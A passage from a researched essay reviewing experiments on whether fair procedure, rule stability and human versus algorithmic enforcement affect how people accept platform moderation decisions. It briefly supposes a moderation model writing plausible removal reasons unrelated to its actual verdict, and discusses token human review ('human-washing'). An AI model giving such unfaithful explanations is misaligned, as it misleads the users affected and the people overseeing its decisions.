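Esaiasson and colleagues mostly compared procedures that a decent democracy might use. They conclude that such a government has little to gain by improving its procedures, but this doesn't imply that it could behave outrageously without consequence. In one experiment, the organisers forced a class that had already reached a decision to vote again, in favour of the side that had lost. Compared with a fair vote, this had an effect of 0.135, their second-largest effect of procedure and more than half the size of the outcome effect in the same classes. A rule changed in secret, enforced at once and applied to old posts is closer to the rigged vote than to a choice between experts and a referendum.

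Esaiasson and colleagues also distinguish policy decisions, which affect many people at once, from decisions about one person, such as refusing a building permit. Most research that supports fair procedure concerns decisions about individuals. The noon removal involved both kinds. The edit to the slur list was a policy decision, so on this evidence consultation might not have made its opponents much more willing to accept it. The removal was a decision about one user, like a roadside stop, so how the platform treated the user might have mattered more.

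The people a platform most needs to persuade are those who dislike its decision, and they are also the hardest to convince that it listened. In a separate experiment and case study of how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson et al. found that listening to people and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. But the benefit depended on people believing that the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the decision found this hard to believe.

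### When a fair manner serves a bad rule

If a polite explanation makes people accept decisions they dislike, as the procedural theorists claim, a platform could use politeness to win acceptance for rules that nobody ought to accept. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who reviewed the field in 2005, warned that people's preference for fair procedure leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". The students who valued speaking after the decision was final illustrate this concern.

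In *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?*, Fu, Xu and Zhang (2025) used unpopular controls to test directly whether bare legality makes people consider state power legitimate. Bare legality means the consistent enforcement of formal rules without rights or courts that restrain the government. The researchers showed 1,040 urban Chinese residents four stories about an unnamed country that restricted street vendors, fireworks, online series and forum posts. In some versions the government issued formal rules, and in some of those it also published the rules, trained the people who enforced them, or gave an explanation to affected people who asked. The amount of censorship was the same in every version.

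In one story, which closely resembles platform moderation, a streaming service removes a popular South Korean series under new content rules, and a disappointed viewer asks why. In some versions the service does not answer, and in others it replies that the series exceeded the limit on violent and vulgar scenes.

Answering such requests raised the perceived legitimacy of the action by about 0.3 standard deviations, and training the enforcers raised it by about 0.15. Neither issuing formal rules nor publishing them raised it. A second survey of 420 people confirmed that answering helped whether or not a formal law existed. Respondents who saw all four improvements in every story also trusted the unnamed government 0.4 standard deviations more than those who read only about secret rules, untrained enforcers and unanswered requests.

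Explanations and accurate enforcement increased acceptance even of censorship, and a platform's model that applies each new wording accurately might get some of the same credit as trained officials. But training made no difference in the streaming story, perhaps, as Fu and colleagues suggest, because respondents did not believe that anyone could censor television lawfully. The respondents were also reading about somebody else, and a person whose own post has just disappeared might care much more about whether the rule was public.

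The study found no effect from publishing the rules, which is a problem for the view that people want predictability above all. Fu and colleagues think respondents may have doubted that they could understand the rules. They also note that even consistent enforcement does little for predictability when laws are too complex for ordinary readers or change too often, as happens under fast revision. On their account, people may value trained enforcement for its own sake, as a sign that the state is acting neutrally and not on a whim. That would help explain why users might accept weekly rule changes from a platform they believed to be impartial, even though they couldn't keep up with them.

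In the Chinese results, a courteous answer made censorship more acceptable without giving anyone more freedom or any power to overturn the decision, so it did not add normative legitimacy. A procedure gives people a real reason to accept an authority's decisions only if it constrains the authority, for example through an appeal that can succeed or a comment period that sometimes changes the rule. A platform that collects objections to its slur list and has never changed an entry offers users a more pleasant experience but no better reason to comply. Satisfaction surveys don't show which kind of procedure a platform has, so an outsider would need to know how often objections succeed.

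The sceptics' two complaints weaken each other. If procedure hardly affects acceptance, as Esaiasson and colleagues found, platforms cannot use it to manipulate people much. If it affects acceptance a good deal, manipulation is a serious worry, but the case for fair treatment is also strong.

### What each side predicts about a rule changed overnight

Suppose a platform bans the nickname overnight. It enforces the ban silently on half its users. The other half get a notice with reasons, equal enforcement, a chance to object and a human who reads their objections. Some users in each half want the ban and others oppose it. The next day the platform asks everyone how willing they are to accept the new rule, from 0 to 100.

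The table assumes that opponents who get the silent treatment score 40. The "outcome decides" column adds the average Swedish effects, 4 points for fair procedure and 33 for getting the preferred rule. Nobody has estimated these figures for platforms, so the "procedure decides" column swaps the two effects to show what a strong version of that view would mean.

| User | Outcome decides | Procedure decides |
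|---|---|---|
| Opposes the ban, silent edit | 40 | 40 |
| Opposes the ban, fair procedure | 44 | 73 |
| Supports the ban, silent edit | 73 | 44 |
| Supports the ban, fair procedure | 77 | 77 |

The theories agree about users who got both the rule they wanted and good treatment, and about users who got neither. They differ about an opponent of the rule whom the platform treated well and a supporter whom it ignored. The supporter will accept the rule far more readily if outcomes decide acceptance, but the opponent will if procedure does.

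Tyler's findings on defendants imply that supporters and opponents of the ban should accept it about equally if they rate the platform's conduct as equally fair. The outcome view predicts that the supporters will still accept it much more readily.

If the platform took a month over the same ban and treated everyone just as well, supporters of the procedural and outcome views wouldn't expect much change in the scores, whereas defenders of stable rules would expect acceptance to be higher. Pace could still matter under procedural theory, because Leventhal counted consistency over time as part of fairness, and experiments can test this by varying that consistency. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority even when they don't reconcile people to a particular decision, so both sides could expect users treated fairly through ten overnight edits to trust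 the platform more by the eleventh. The outcome view still predicts that opponents of the eleventh edit will be much less willing to accept it than its supporters.

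## Whether people object to change itself

Defenders of stable rules expect a platform to lose some support when it changes a rule overnight, even if the new wording is no worse than the old. This is hard to test because users who complain about the ban on the nickname may dislike the ban itself, how the platform introduced it, or the fact that the rule changed, and most studies of rule changes don't separate these reasons. The most useful evidence comes from people who got something better than they expected, and from employees whose rules changed and then changed back.

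### A promise broken for the better

Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure include consistency over time and attention to the views of those affected. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) tested the two against each other in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*. They told some students that they would have a chance to give their opinion before a decision, known as voice, and told others that they would not. They kept their word to some students in each group and broke it to the rest, and the students then judged how fair the procedure had been.

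Students who expected no voice thought the procedure less fair if they got it than if they didn't, even though people in most experiments value voice. Students who expected voice and didn't get it also thought the procedure less fair than those who had never expected any.

The poor reception of an unexpected voice is the best support for the idea that people dislike change as such. Suppose a platform has consulted a panel of users on every addition to its slur list for a year, and then adds the nickname overnight without asking them. Given these results, its users may judge it more harshly than the users of a platform that has never consulted anyone. The same goes for a platform that bans a word, promises to reconsider the ban within two weeks and then doesn't.

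The students who expected no say thought it fairer to have none, so a platform could well raise its ratings by promising nothing. But their judgement is evidence only about perceived legitimacy. People who have learned to expect little are easier to satisfy, which does not give anyone a better right to rule them.

The experiment tested one broken promise about procedure, whereas a platform that keeps editing its slur list is repeatedly changing the substance of its rules. How well the result applies to such a platform depends on what users expect. Every edit breaks an expectation if users expect yesterday's wording to apply today, but not if they have come to expect weekly edits, in which case a platform that suddenly stopped revising its rules would be inconsistent. The experimenters told the students what to expect, but most users have only a vague idea of how often a platform rewrites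 its rules. Terms of service that reserve the right to change the rules at any time probably do little to change this, since few people read them.

### Employees whose rules changed back

A reform that the government later repeals helps test whether people object to change itself, because it involves two changes in opposite directions. If they do, their opinion of an employer should fall when it introduces the new rules and fall again, or at least not recover, when it withdraws them.

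The US government has gone through this sequence more than once. In early 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set out to replace the pay scale that had covered most civil servants since 1949. According to the Defense Department's OSD Historical Office (2017), the new National Security Personnel System tied pay to performance and rewrote the rules on promotion, discipline, reassignment, hiring and labour relations, partly to give managers more freedom to reward their best staff. Officials tried to move quickly and ran into enough trouble that the department put the system on hold. Congress then limited its use, and a new president backed its repeal.

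Rubin and Weinberg (2016), in *Does Changing the Rules Really Matter?*, used ten years of government staff surveys to follow perceptions of procedural justice in the department before the reform, while it was in force and after the repeal. The department itself had said that the system would succeed only if employees thought it fair. Rubin and Weinberg compared the department with the rest of the government, and managers with other employees. If ΔE is the change in employees' ratings over a period and ΔM the change in managers', their method amounts to calculating

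(ΔE at Defense − ΔE elsewhere) − (ΔM at Defense − ΔM elsewhere)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of ordinary employees who call their workplace fair falls by 8 points at Defense and 3 elsewhere, while the share of managers who do so rises by 1 point at Defense and falls by 1 elsewhere. Relative to the change elsewhere, the share at Defense has fallen by 5 points among employees and risen by 2 among managers, so the reform has moved employees 7 points further from their managers than the general trend can explain.

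Rubin and Weinberg found that managers and employees reacted differently, and that trends across the government did not account for the difference. Both groups went through the same changes at the same pace, so pace alone cannot explain why their views moved in different ways. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that people object to change. The likeliest reason is that managers gained more from the reform, which gave them discretion over employees. Managers may also have heard more about the plans beforehand and so been less surprised.

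The Department of Homeland Security went through something similar at about the same time. Its MaxHR system restricted employees' access to grievances and appeals and put new staff on probation for up to two years instead of the standard one. Hur and Perry (2020), in *Job Security Rule Changes and Employee Organizational Commitment*, compared the department's staff with other federal employees and found that the new job security rules of 2005 weakened staff commitment to the department. Repealing the rules in 2007 raised commitment by as much as 10 percentage points, to a higher level than before the reform.

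The second change, coming about two years after the first, did no visible damage. Employees seem to have cared much more about what a change did to them than about having to get used to another one. But the government had assembled the department from 22 existing bodies only a few years earlier, so commitment might have grown anyway as the new organisation settled down. Comparing the department with older agencies does not rule this out. Commitment is also not the same as believing the rules are fair, although the two probably go together.

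Surveys taken after a change can make people seem to have adapted when those who objected have left. Gallup found that federal workers became less engaged than state and local government workers after the reforms of 2025, and that their experience of work had largely recovered by the end of that year. Gallup takes this as a sign that the workforce has adapted, but many people had resigned or retired in the meantime. If 30 of 100 employees are engaged and 10 of the others leave, the engaged share rises from 30% to 33% without anyone changing their mind. Platforms face the same problem when they survey users six months after an unpopular rule change, because the people who minded most may have closed their accounts.

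### Treating people alike under a rule that stays put

Some experiments on "consistency" test whether a rule is applied consistently, not whether people object when it changes. In *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018) gave 150 public works managers in the south-eastern United States a story about a workplace rule. It required a supervisor to suspend without pay anyone who had arrived late four times in one pay period without an excuse. The rule was either written or unwritten, and the organisation applied it either consistently or inconsistently. Each manager read one version and said whether they would follow the rule.

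| | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

Overall, 81% of managers who read about a consistently applied rule would follow it, against 57% of the others. Borry and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that an organisation does not exempt particular people or groups. The rule in the story never changed, so we cannot infer from these figures what the managers would have done if the limit had been three late arrivals last month and five the month before.

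The managers were also deciding whether to punish somebody else, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the late employee would accept the suspension. They show when a human enforcer will bend a rule, which is one of the problems an AI system removes. Borry and colleagues surveyed staff at two local governments and found a weaker link between consistency and people's own attitudes to following rules. Each step up in consistency, from few rules to some and from some to most, went with a rise of about 0.4 points on an attitude scale from 0 to 12. The link appeared only where most of the rules were in writing.

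One part of the theory behind these experiments does apply to rules that change fast. Borry and colleagues expected consistency to matter because people who are unsure how to behave look at what others in their position get away with. Suppose a platform exempts every joke posted before eleven o'clock. Someone who joins in the afternoon sees dozens of posts with the nickname, concludes that it is allowed, and has a post removed for using it. The exemption protects the earlier users from retroactive punishment, but it also leaves up examples that mislead everyone else. A label on the older posts ("allowed under an earlier rule") would help.

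Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2021), in *Being consistent matters*, asked a sample of Americans to react to a federal jury summons, varying whether officials applied the rules consistently and whether the person got a favourable outcome. Participants saw less red tape, meaning rules that feel burdensome and pointless, when officials were consistent and when the outcome was favourable. Consistency helped more when the outcome was favourable, which is a problem for a platform that hopes consistent enforcement will win over the users it rules against.

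This experiment also varied how officials applied a procedure, not how often anyone rewrote it. A platform that changes its rule on Monday and applies the new wording to every user on Tuesday would count as consistent in both experiments. Neither experiment therefore supports critics of rapid edits, or proves that equal enforcement makes up for instability.

### Reddit communities that added a rule

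The largest study of real rule changes online suggests the opposite of the student experiment. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, used archived pages to reconstruct the rules of 5,225 Reddit communities between April 2018 and December 2023. The average set of rules lasted 378 days. To measure opinion of how communities were run, they collected 3.8 million public posts and comments on the subject and used a language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. In the average community, 11% of these posts and comments were positive and 32% were negative.

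They then examined 6,645 cases in which a community added a rule and they could date the change to within a week. For each one, they compared comments about the moderators in the year before with those in each two-month period afterwards. Immediately after the addition, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77, or about six more positive comments and eight fewer negative ones per 1,000. By about six months after the change, opinion had returned to where it started.

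The gain is too small to justify redesigning a platform, but defenders of stable rules would have predicted a fall, and on average there was none. Leibmann and colleagues suggest that a new rule also shows members that the moderators have noticed a problem and are responding to it. That would explain why the effect fades, since a rule against spam goes on removing spam for years, but members get used to the idea that the moderators are paying attention.

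The study cannot show that the rule caused the improvement. Moderators often add a rule after an incident, so the months before it may have been unusually bad and opinion might have recovered without it. But in that case opinion should have settled above its starting point, and instead it returned there. A burst of activity by the moderators fits this fading better. A team that recruits two keen new members may answer more messages, remove more abuse and add a rule in the same month, and the goodwill may come from the answered messages. Leibmann and colleagues could not find out why each community changed its rules, and they did not compare these communities with similar ones that had left their rules alone. They suggest randomised trials as a remedy.

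Their measure also covers only what people wrote in public about their moderators in general, so it misses members who resented the new rule in silence. There were too few rule additions to analyse different kinds of rule separately. That matters because communities with rules phrased as prohibitions tended to have more negative talk about their governance than communities without them, while communities whose rules said what to do had more positive talk. A ban on a nickname might therefore have been received worse than the average addition.

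The study is least informative about speed. Changes that come a year apart give people time to learn each new rule, and a single addition in a quiet year stands out as a response to something. The benefit of one new rule can't be multiplied by the number of rules added. If a community added one rule a day, about 180 of them would be less than six months old at any time. If each raised the positive share by an average of 0.3 points over those six months, roughly half the initial gain, together they would add 54 points to a share that starts at 11%. It is far more likely that members would stop reading the announcements and come to see each new rule as more clutter rather than a sign of care.

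### Who asked for the change

People may see a new rule as attention or as interference depending on who wanted it. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of 34 communities on Reddit, Fandom's fan encyclopedias, and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. They asked where the rules had come from and why they had changed.

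Many rule changes responded to problems that members could see for themselves. The leader of a server for musicians in one city restricted self-promotion when advertisements started to crowd out conversation. During the pandemic, a Reddit community gathered a flood of nearly identical posts into a single thread. Growth often led to new rules because newcomers brought habits that didn't fit.

Decline could lead to looser rules instead. Editors of one fan encyclopedia complained of feeling "suffocated", and its leaders relaxed some requirements. When a television series ended and its subreddit emptied, the moderators discussed whether to start allowing jokes and fan fiction. Leibmann and colleagues counted only added rules, so their study doesn't show how members react when a rule is removed.

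Members of one community that exchanges goods by post were angry that the rules did not change. According to one of the current leaders, the previous leaders lost their positions because they had made no rules to protect people from scams. The members voted in a new team, which immediately required photographs to verify items and a form of payment suited to buying goods. These members took the unchanging rules as evidence that nobody was in charge. The episode supports the defenders of fast revision, but the old leaders' fault was that they had long done nothing about a known problem, and a change within a month would presumably have satisfied people as well as a change within an hour.

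Some communities consulted their members before changing rules. One subreddit's moderators surveyed members every quarter and offered them several ways of handling advertisements from company blogs. Another community put disputed rules to a poll, and when the vote split evenly it waited a month and polled again. In other communities, leaders decided without asking members. The founder of a fan encyclopedia came back after six months away, judged the rules too lax and changed them without consulting the other administrators. Leaders of Fediverse servers, who often pay for the server themselves, rarely changed their rules and rarely consulted anyone when they did. None of the 34 communities gave its members a binding vote.

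Kiene and colleagues spoke only to leaders, who have reasons to remember a change as something the members wanted. An editor whose pages vanished the week the founder returned might describe that return quite differently. They also found that one group of moderators periodically rewrote its rules to match how it was already enforcing them. These rewrites should bother nobody, since members' posts would be treated as before, but an archive would record each one as a change. Counts of edits can therefore exaggerate instability as well as understate it.

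### Conditions that could reconcile the findings

The students disliked a surprise that improved their position, while the Reddit communities spoke slightly better of moderators who had just added a restriction. The two groups had reason to expect different things. The experimenters had told the students how the decision would be made, but no moderator promises that a list of rules is complete, and someone who has watched spam pile up for weeks may well expect a rule against it. Some of the Reddit members had also probably asked for the rule, whereas the students had not asked for a voice.

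Whether a change is a gain or a loss explains more of the evidence from government employees. Homeland Security staff's commitment fell when they lost protections in 2005 and rose when they regained them in 2007. But this doesn't explain all the evidence, because the students saw the procedure as less fair when they were unexpectedly given a voice, even though that was a gain.

A single edit can meet these conditions for some people and fail them for others. Members of the religious group who had reported the nickname for weeks would see the eleven o'clock ban as an answer to their complaints, much as the Reddit members might. The user whose joke was removed at noon had not asked for the ban, did not expect it and was worse off. The average rating of the platform's legitimacy across both groups could stay the same even if the edit had changed each group's view considerably.

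The evidence is thinnest on how often rules change. Every change in these studies happened once, or was one of a few spread over years. Repeated changes could get people used to change, as the student experiment hints, or reduce the goodwill that an occasional new rule seems to bring, or do one and then the other.

A platform could test whether people object to change itself by repeatedly changing a rule that nobody cares about. Suppose a forum requires a date in the title of each post and switches its position between the beginning and the end once a week. After twelve switches the rule is back where it began, so these users have the same rule as a comparison group whose rule never changed. If they now think less of the forum's right to set its rules, the switching must be the reason. The forum could separate dislike of change from dislike of surprise by telling half of them at the start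 that the position will change every Monday. Defenders of stable rules should expect support to fall in both halves, but if surprise is the problem, it should fall mainly among the users who had no warning. To avoid punishing anyone for an arbitrary rule, the forum could correct the titles itself and tell users that it had done so.

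## Whether people accept an algorithm as enforcer

The user whose joke was removed at noon might also complain that no person read it. Researchers can study this complaint separately from the pace of rule changes. They describe a decision to many people, tell some that a human made it and others that a machine did, and ask everyone how fair or legitimate it was.

### Four kinds of moderator

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users to judge four moderation decisions each. The researchers collected 58 real Facebook posts that might break the rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, and used a preliminary survey to find nine that divided opinion. Each decision combined one of these nine posts, a random outcome (taken down or left up) and one of four moderators: a paid contractor, an algorithm,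 a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, for example that the moderator could be trusted and that it should have the authority to decide, so totals could range from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, and both differences were statistically significant. For a platform replacing its reviewers with AI, the comparison between algorithms and contractors is more relevant. Algorithms scored 0.8 points lower than contractors, but with so few participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from two points lower to slightly higher.

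Agreement with the decision mattered much more. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the largest gap between moderators. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel raised it about as much as one step towards agreement on a five-step scale. One of the five statements was about satisfaction with how the decision was handled, so the score partly measures agreement itself. But Pan and colleagues also analysed each statement separately and got consistent results, and their findings fit the Swedish experiments on outcomes and procedures. However, they had chosen posts that people argue about. Nearly everyone wants obvious spam removed, so agreement would explain much less of the variation in how users see its removal.

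When participants compared the four, 51% named the algorithm the most impartial, and 9% named the contractor. On trust, 30% thought the algorithm the most trustworthy and 34% the least, nearly as many as named the contractor least trustworthy. A quarter said that algorithms cannot handle the nuance and context of human language, and 16% pointed out that a company could program its own bias into one. By Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, the algorithm did well on bias suppression and badly on accuracy.

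Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), also lists expert panels as more legitimate than contractors, although that one-point difference was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft moderation guidelines. This goes beyond their evidence, because the experts in their experiment made moderation decisions and did not write rules. Having a panel draft the guidelines would also be hard to combine with same-day edits, unless the panel wrote the general principle and reviewed the staff's changes afterwards.

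An experiment with TikTok users found much the same in two countries with less research on this question. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports a pre-registered survey of 304 people in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The decisions came from an algorithm, human moderators, a government agency or civil society organisations, and users could contest only some of them. In both countries, agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on perceived legitimacy. Who made the decision and whether users could contest it made little difference by themselves, with slight benefits only in Indonesia.

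The right to contest a decision did matter when an algorithm made it. Contestable algorithmic decisions got the highest ratings when respondents agreed with them, but ratings dropped significantly when respondents disagreed. The right to contest therefore failed to win over the people who had a reason to use it. Perhaps it reminds people who dislike a decision that the algorithm makes mistakes. But the respondents only read about a decision, and someone who appealed and won might feel differently.

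In *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, a doctoral thesis on TikTok in the same two countries, Liu argues that governments politicise moderation while TikTok presents it as non-political, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. This may be one reason respondents cared so little about who had made the decision.

### Human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a story in which a man named John Smith is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, is kept in jail before his trial on a drug charge, or is given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and both were described as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

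| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund refused | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail denied | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Maximum sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The average gap was 0.47 points. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in 2021 and found a gap of 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about a human judge would give the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

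The gap seems to widen as the stakes rise, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. The story affected scores more than the judge did, since even the human who refused the refund scored well below the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence. The refund story is the closest of the three to a platform's dispute with a user, because the company's own terms sent the customer to arbitration. Participants may have distrusted that arrangement, or simply thought that John deserved his money back.

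Other research on stakes found the opposite. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, describe an earlier study in which people preferred the algorithm when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges rather than a parking fine. The stakes therefore do not reliably predict whether people will accept a machine.

The severity of the penalty matters even when humans impose it. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, showed 200 American social media users invented posts that a moderator had removed, then told them whether the moderator had warned the author or permanently banned them. For offensive but legal posts, participants rated fairness at about 4.2 out of 5 on average with a warning and 3.7 with a ban. That difference is roughly as large, relative to the scale, as the gap between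 human and AI judges. A platform that loses perceived fairness by automating its decisions might therefore recover much of it by punishing less. For posts about terrorism, however, participants rated bans at least as fair as warnings.

### Simple tasks and questions of judgement

Acceptance follows a somewhat clearer pattern by type of task. In a study of public employees that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, participants thought humans were fairer at complex tasks that are hard to measure and algorithms were fairer at simple ones. But students in another study preferred an algorithm to a human committee for university admissions, which is not a simple task.

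A platform faces both kinds of task, sometimes under the same rule. Checking whether a post contains a listed word is simple, but deciding whether its author is quoting the word to condemn it takes judgement. If the pattern holds online, users might accept a machine that enforces an outright ban on the nickname and object more once staff add an exception for quotation, even though the exception improves the rule. Modern language models can apply such an exception, but users may still believe that machines miss context.

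### A person who signs off

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how much of a decision a human needs to keep. In their experiment, 1,598 people in the United States read about police choosing where to search people for weapons, schools choosing pupils, and immigration officials choosing where refugees should live. The stories did not reveal the results, so nobody could be pleased or disappointed by them. Each participant read about one of four arrangements.

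| Who decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 |
| A human who always does a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that no human can override | 4.64 |

People rated a full human analysis combined with an algorithm as fairest. They rated the algorithm alone as least fair, though still above the middle of the scale. Ratings did not differ significantly between a human who worked alone and one who usually followed the algorithm. Perceived fairness therefore did not fall steadily as the algorithm did more.

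Participants expected the combination to be the most accurate, which explained much of its lead. They thought the human alone and the algorithm alone were about equally accurate, but still rated the algorithm as less fair. By contrast, in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's exploratory analysis of their judges, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. If they are right, a platform could narrow the gap by showing that its AI makes fewer mistakes, though the Bonn result suggests that some dislike would remain. Neither analysis settles the matter, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of decision-maker but not people's beliefs about its accuracy.

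Four years later, a larger study tested how little human involvement is enough for people to see a decision as being as fair as a human's. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to a notice for a talk on the work (Hermstrüwer, 2026). Even a brief review completely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants also rated joint decisions about as fair as human ones, and AI decisions as less fair.

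There is some contrary evidence. A review of research on AI in courts, *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), lists a study in which people had less trust in judges who used AI than in judges who relied on their own expertise. The review also reports that more than 70% of court users support AI in auxiliary roles, so people may accept AI assistance in general and still prefer a judge who works without it.

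Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that the result makes "human-washing" possible, meaning that a token human presence can win acceptance for a flawed automated process. Suppose an AI system removes 100,000 posts a day. A platform would need about 417 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to give each removal a real two-minute review, but only about 17 to approve each one in five seconds. The experiments suggest that users told only that "a human reviewed this decision" might think both reviews equally fair. The five-second review would add perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, because it gives users no better reason to accept the decision.

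Fast revision makes this temptation stronger. Human reviewers' decisions lag behind each edit, so a platform that edits its rules every morning gets less correction from them than one with stable rules. But it may get just as much goodwill from announcing that it has human reviewers.

A human reviewer also reassures some people more than others. In the 2026 experiments, the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the joint procedure less fair than White participants did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a literature review, describes an American study in which people generally disliked the idea of AI judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of it more than others did. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite another study in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to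 a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black officers.

These findings are consistent with each other if people compare the algorithm with the human they would otherwise expect to face. Learning that an official checked the algorithm's work does little to reassure someone who thinks the police or the courts are biased. By the same reasoning, members of the religious group in the opening example might prefer an AI system to moderators who had ignored their reports for years.

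### Hearings and reasons

Besides human review, a hearing or an interpretable decision can narrow the gap. In some versions of the John Smith story, John had a hearing. When an algorithm made the decision, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. In some versions, the decision was also interpretable, so anyone could follow how each factor had contributed to it.

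In the larger of the two studies, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 on average and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30. The combined gain of 0.59 almost exactly offsets the 0.58 drop in ratings for using an algorithm, so an algorithm with both features would seem about as fair as a human with neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who also held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision would still be rated well above the algorithm. The comparison is useful where the human alternative is poor, as it is for a user whose only other option is a contractor with a few seconds to decide.

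A hearing seemed to matter to participants even when an algorithm held it. It raised ratings by 0.23 for the algorithm and 0.36 for the human judge. The difference between these increases is small enough to be chance, although the gap in the earlier study was in the same direction.

Specific reasons appear to have an even larger effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Some letters were signed by an official, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The daycare letter told a mother that her child had no place, and the researchers varied the reason it gave as follows. The right-hand column shows how much higher the human official scored than the automated system on perceived fairness, on a seven-point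 scale.

| Reason in the daycare letter | Human lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.81 |
| The general criteria for allocating places | 0.51 |
| The mother might have got a place if she had considered centres further away | 0.36 |
| The centres she had chosen were full | 0.26 |

Across all three situations, telling people the specific cause made automated decisions seem about 1.2 points fairer and human decisions about 0.8 points fairer, compared with giving no reason. For university admissions, this almost eliminated the advantage of human decisions. Citing only regulations made both kinds of letter seem somewhat fairer but did not narrow the gap between them.

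A notice that a post "violated our Community Standards" is much like the reference to regulations. A more specific notice would read "your post contains a nickname that we banned at eleven o'clock today", and a language model can easily write one for every removal. But in this case, an honest notice would also reveal that the ban came two hours after the post. The daycare letters contained no comparable admission, so their results may not carry over to rules enforced retroactively. Applying those results to removal notices also means assuming that the stated reason is the real one. If a model produced a plausible reason unrelated to its verdict, readers would presumably find the notice just as fair, since they couldn't tell the difference.

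Katsaros, Kim and Tyler argued in a 2023 review that platforms can build fair treatment into automated moderation. They concluded that using algorithms need not rule out giving people a voice, an explanation and respect, even though these seem to require a person, if designers understand what people like and dislike about machines.

The experiments support them best on explanation, reasonably well on voice, and less well on respect. Demir and colleagues found that AI judges scored lower on both the fairness of the procedure and the way they treated people. Software can generate a courteous message without effort, and recipients who know that may not take it as a sign that anyone values them. If Lind and Tyler were right that fair treatment matters because it shows people where they stand in a group, the same words may convey less about that standing when they come from software than from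 a person.

### Attitudes from before language models

Participants in the early experiments had to imagine the algorithm. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia described one that used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques", and they collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pan and colleagues had in mind systems that match posts against databases or learn from labelled examples. Their participants complained that algorithms miss context, which was fairly accurate for the software of the time. A poor rating for such a system is weak evidence of how people would rate one that can read a policy and explain its verdict.

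The newer models are more capable judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), a popular language model decided the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model applied precedent correctly and followed the law more accurately than the judges did. However, its formal approach closely matched that of a group of students, and the paper leaves open whether such strictness makes it a better or worse judge.

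The same doubt applies to platform rules. A human reviewer who sees that the new ban has caught an affectionate joke between two members of the religious group may leave the post up, while a model that follows the wording will remove it. More accurate enforcement helps the platform and its users when staff write rules carefully, but it makes a careless rule more harmful, and the harm can come within an hour of the rule being written.

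*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, gives little support to the idea that people will accept AI enforcement as they get used to AI. Neither people's self-rated knowledge of AI nor their use of generative AI tools significantly predicted whether they would accept the risks of AI in law. Trust in the legal system made no difference either, so a respected institution can't assume that its reputation will extend to its software. Work published in 2026 by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, and by Demir and colleagues, still found a gap in acceptance between AI and human decision-makers, although in both cases it disappeared, at least for most people, once a human was involved.

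### Readers of a story and people who lost a post

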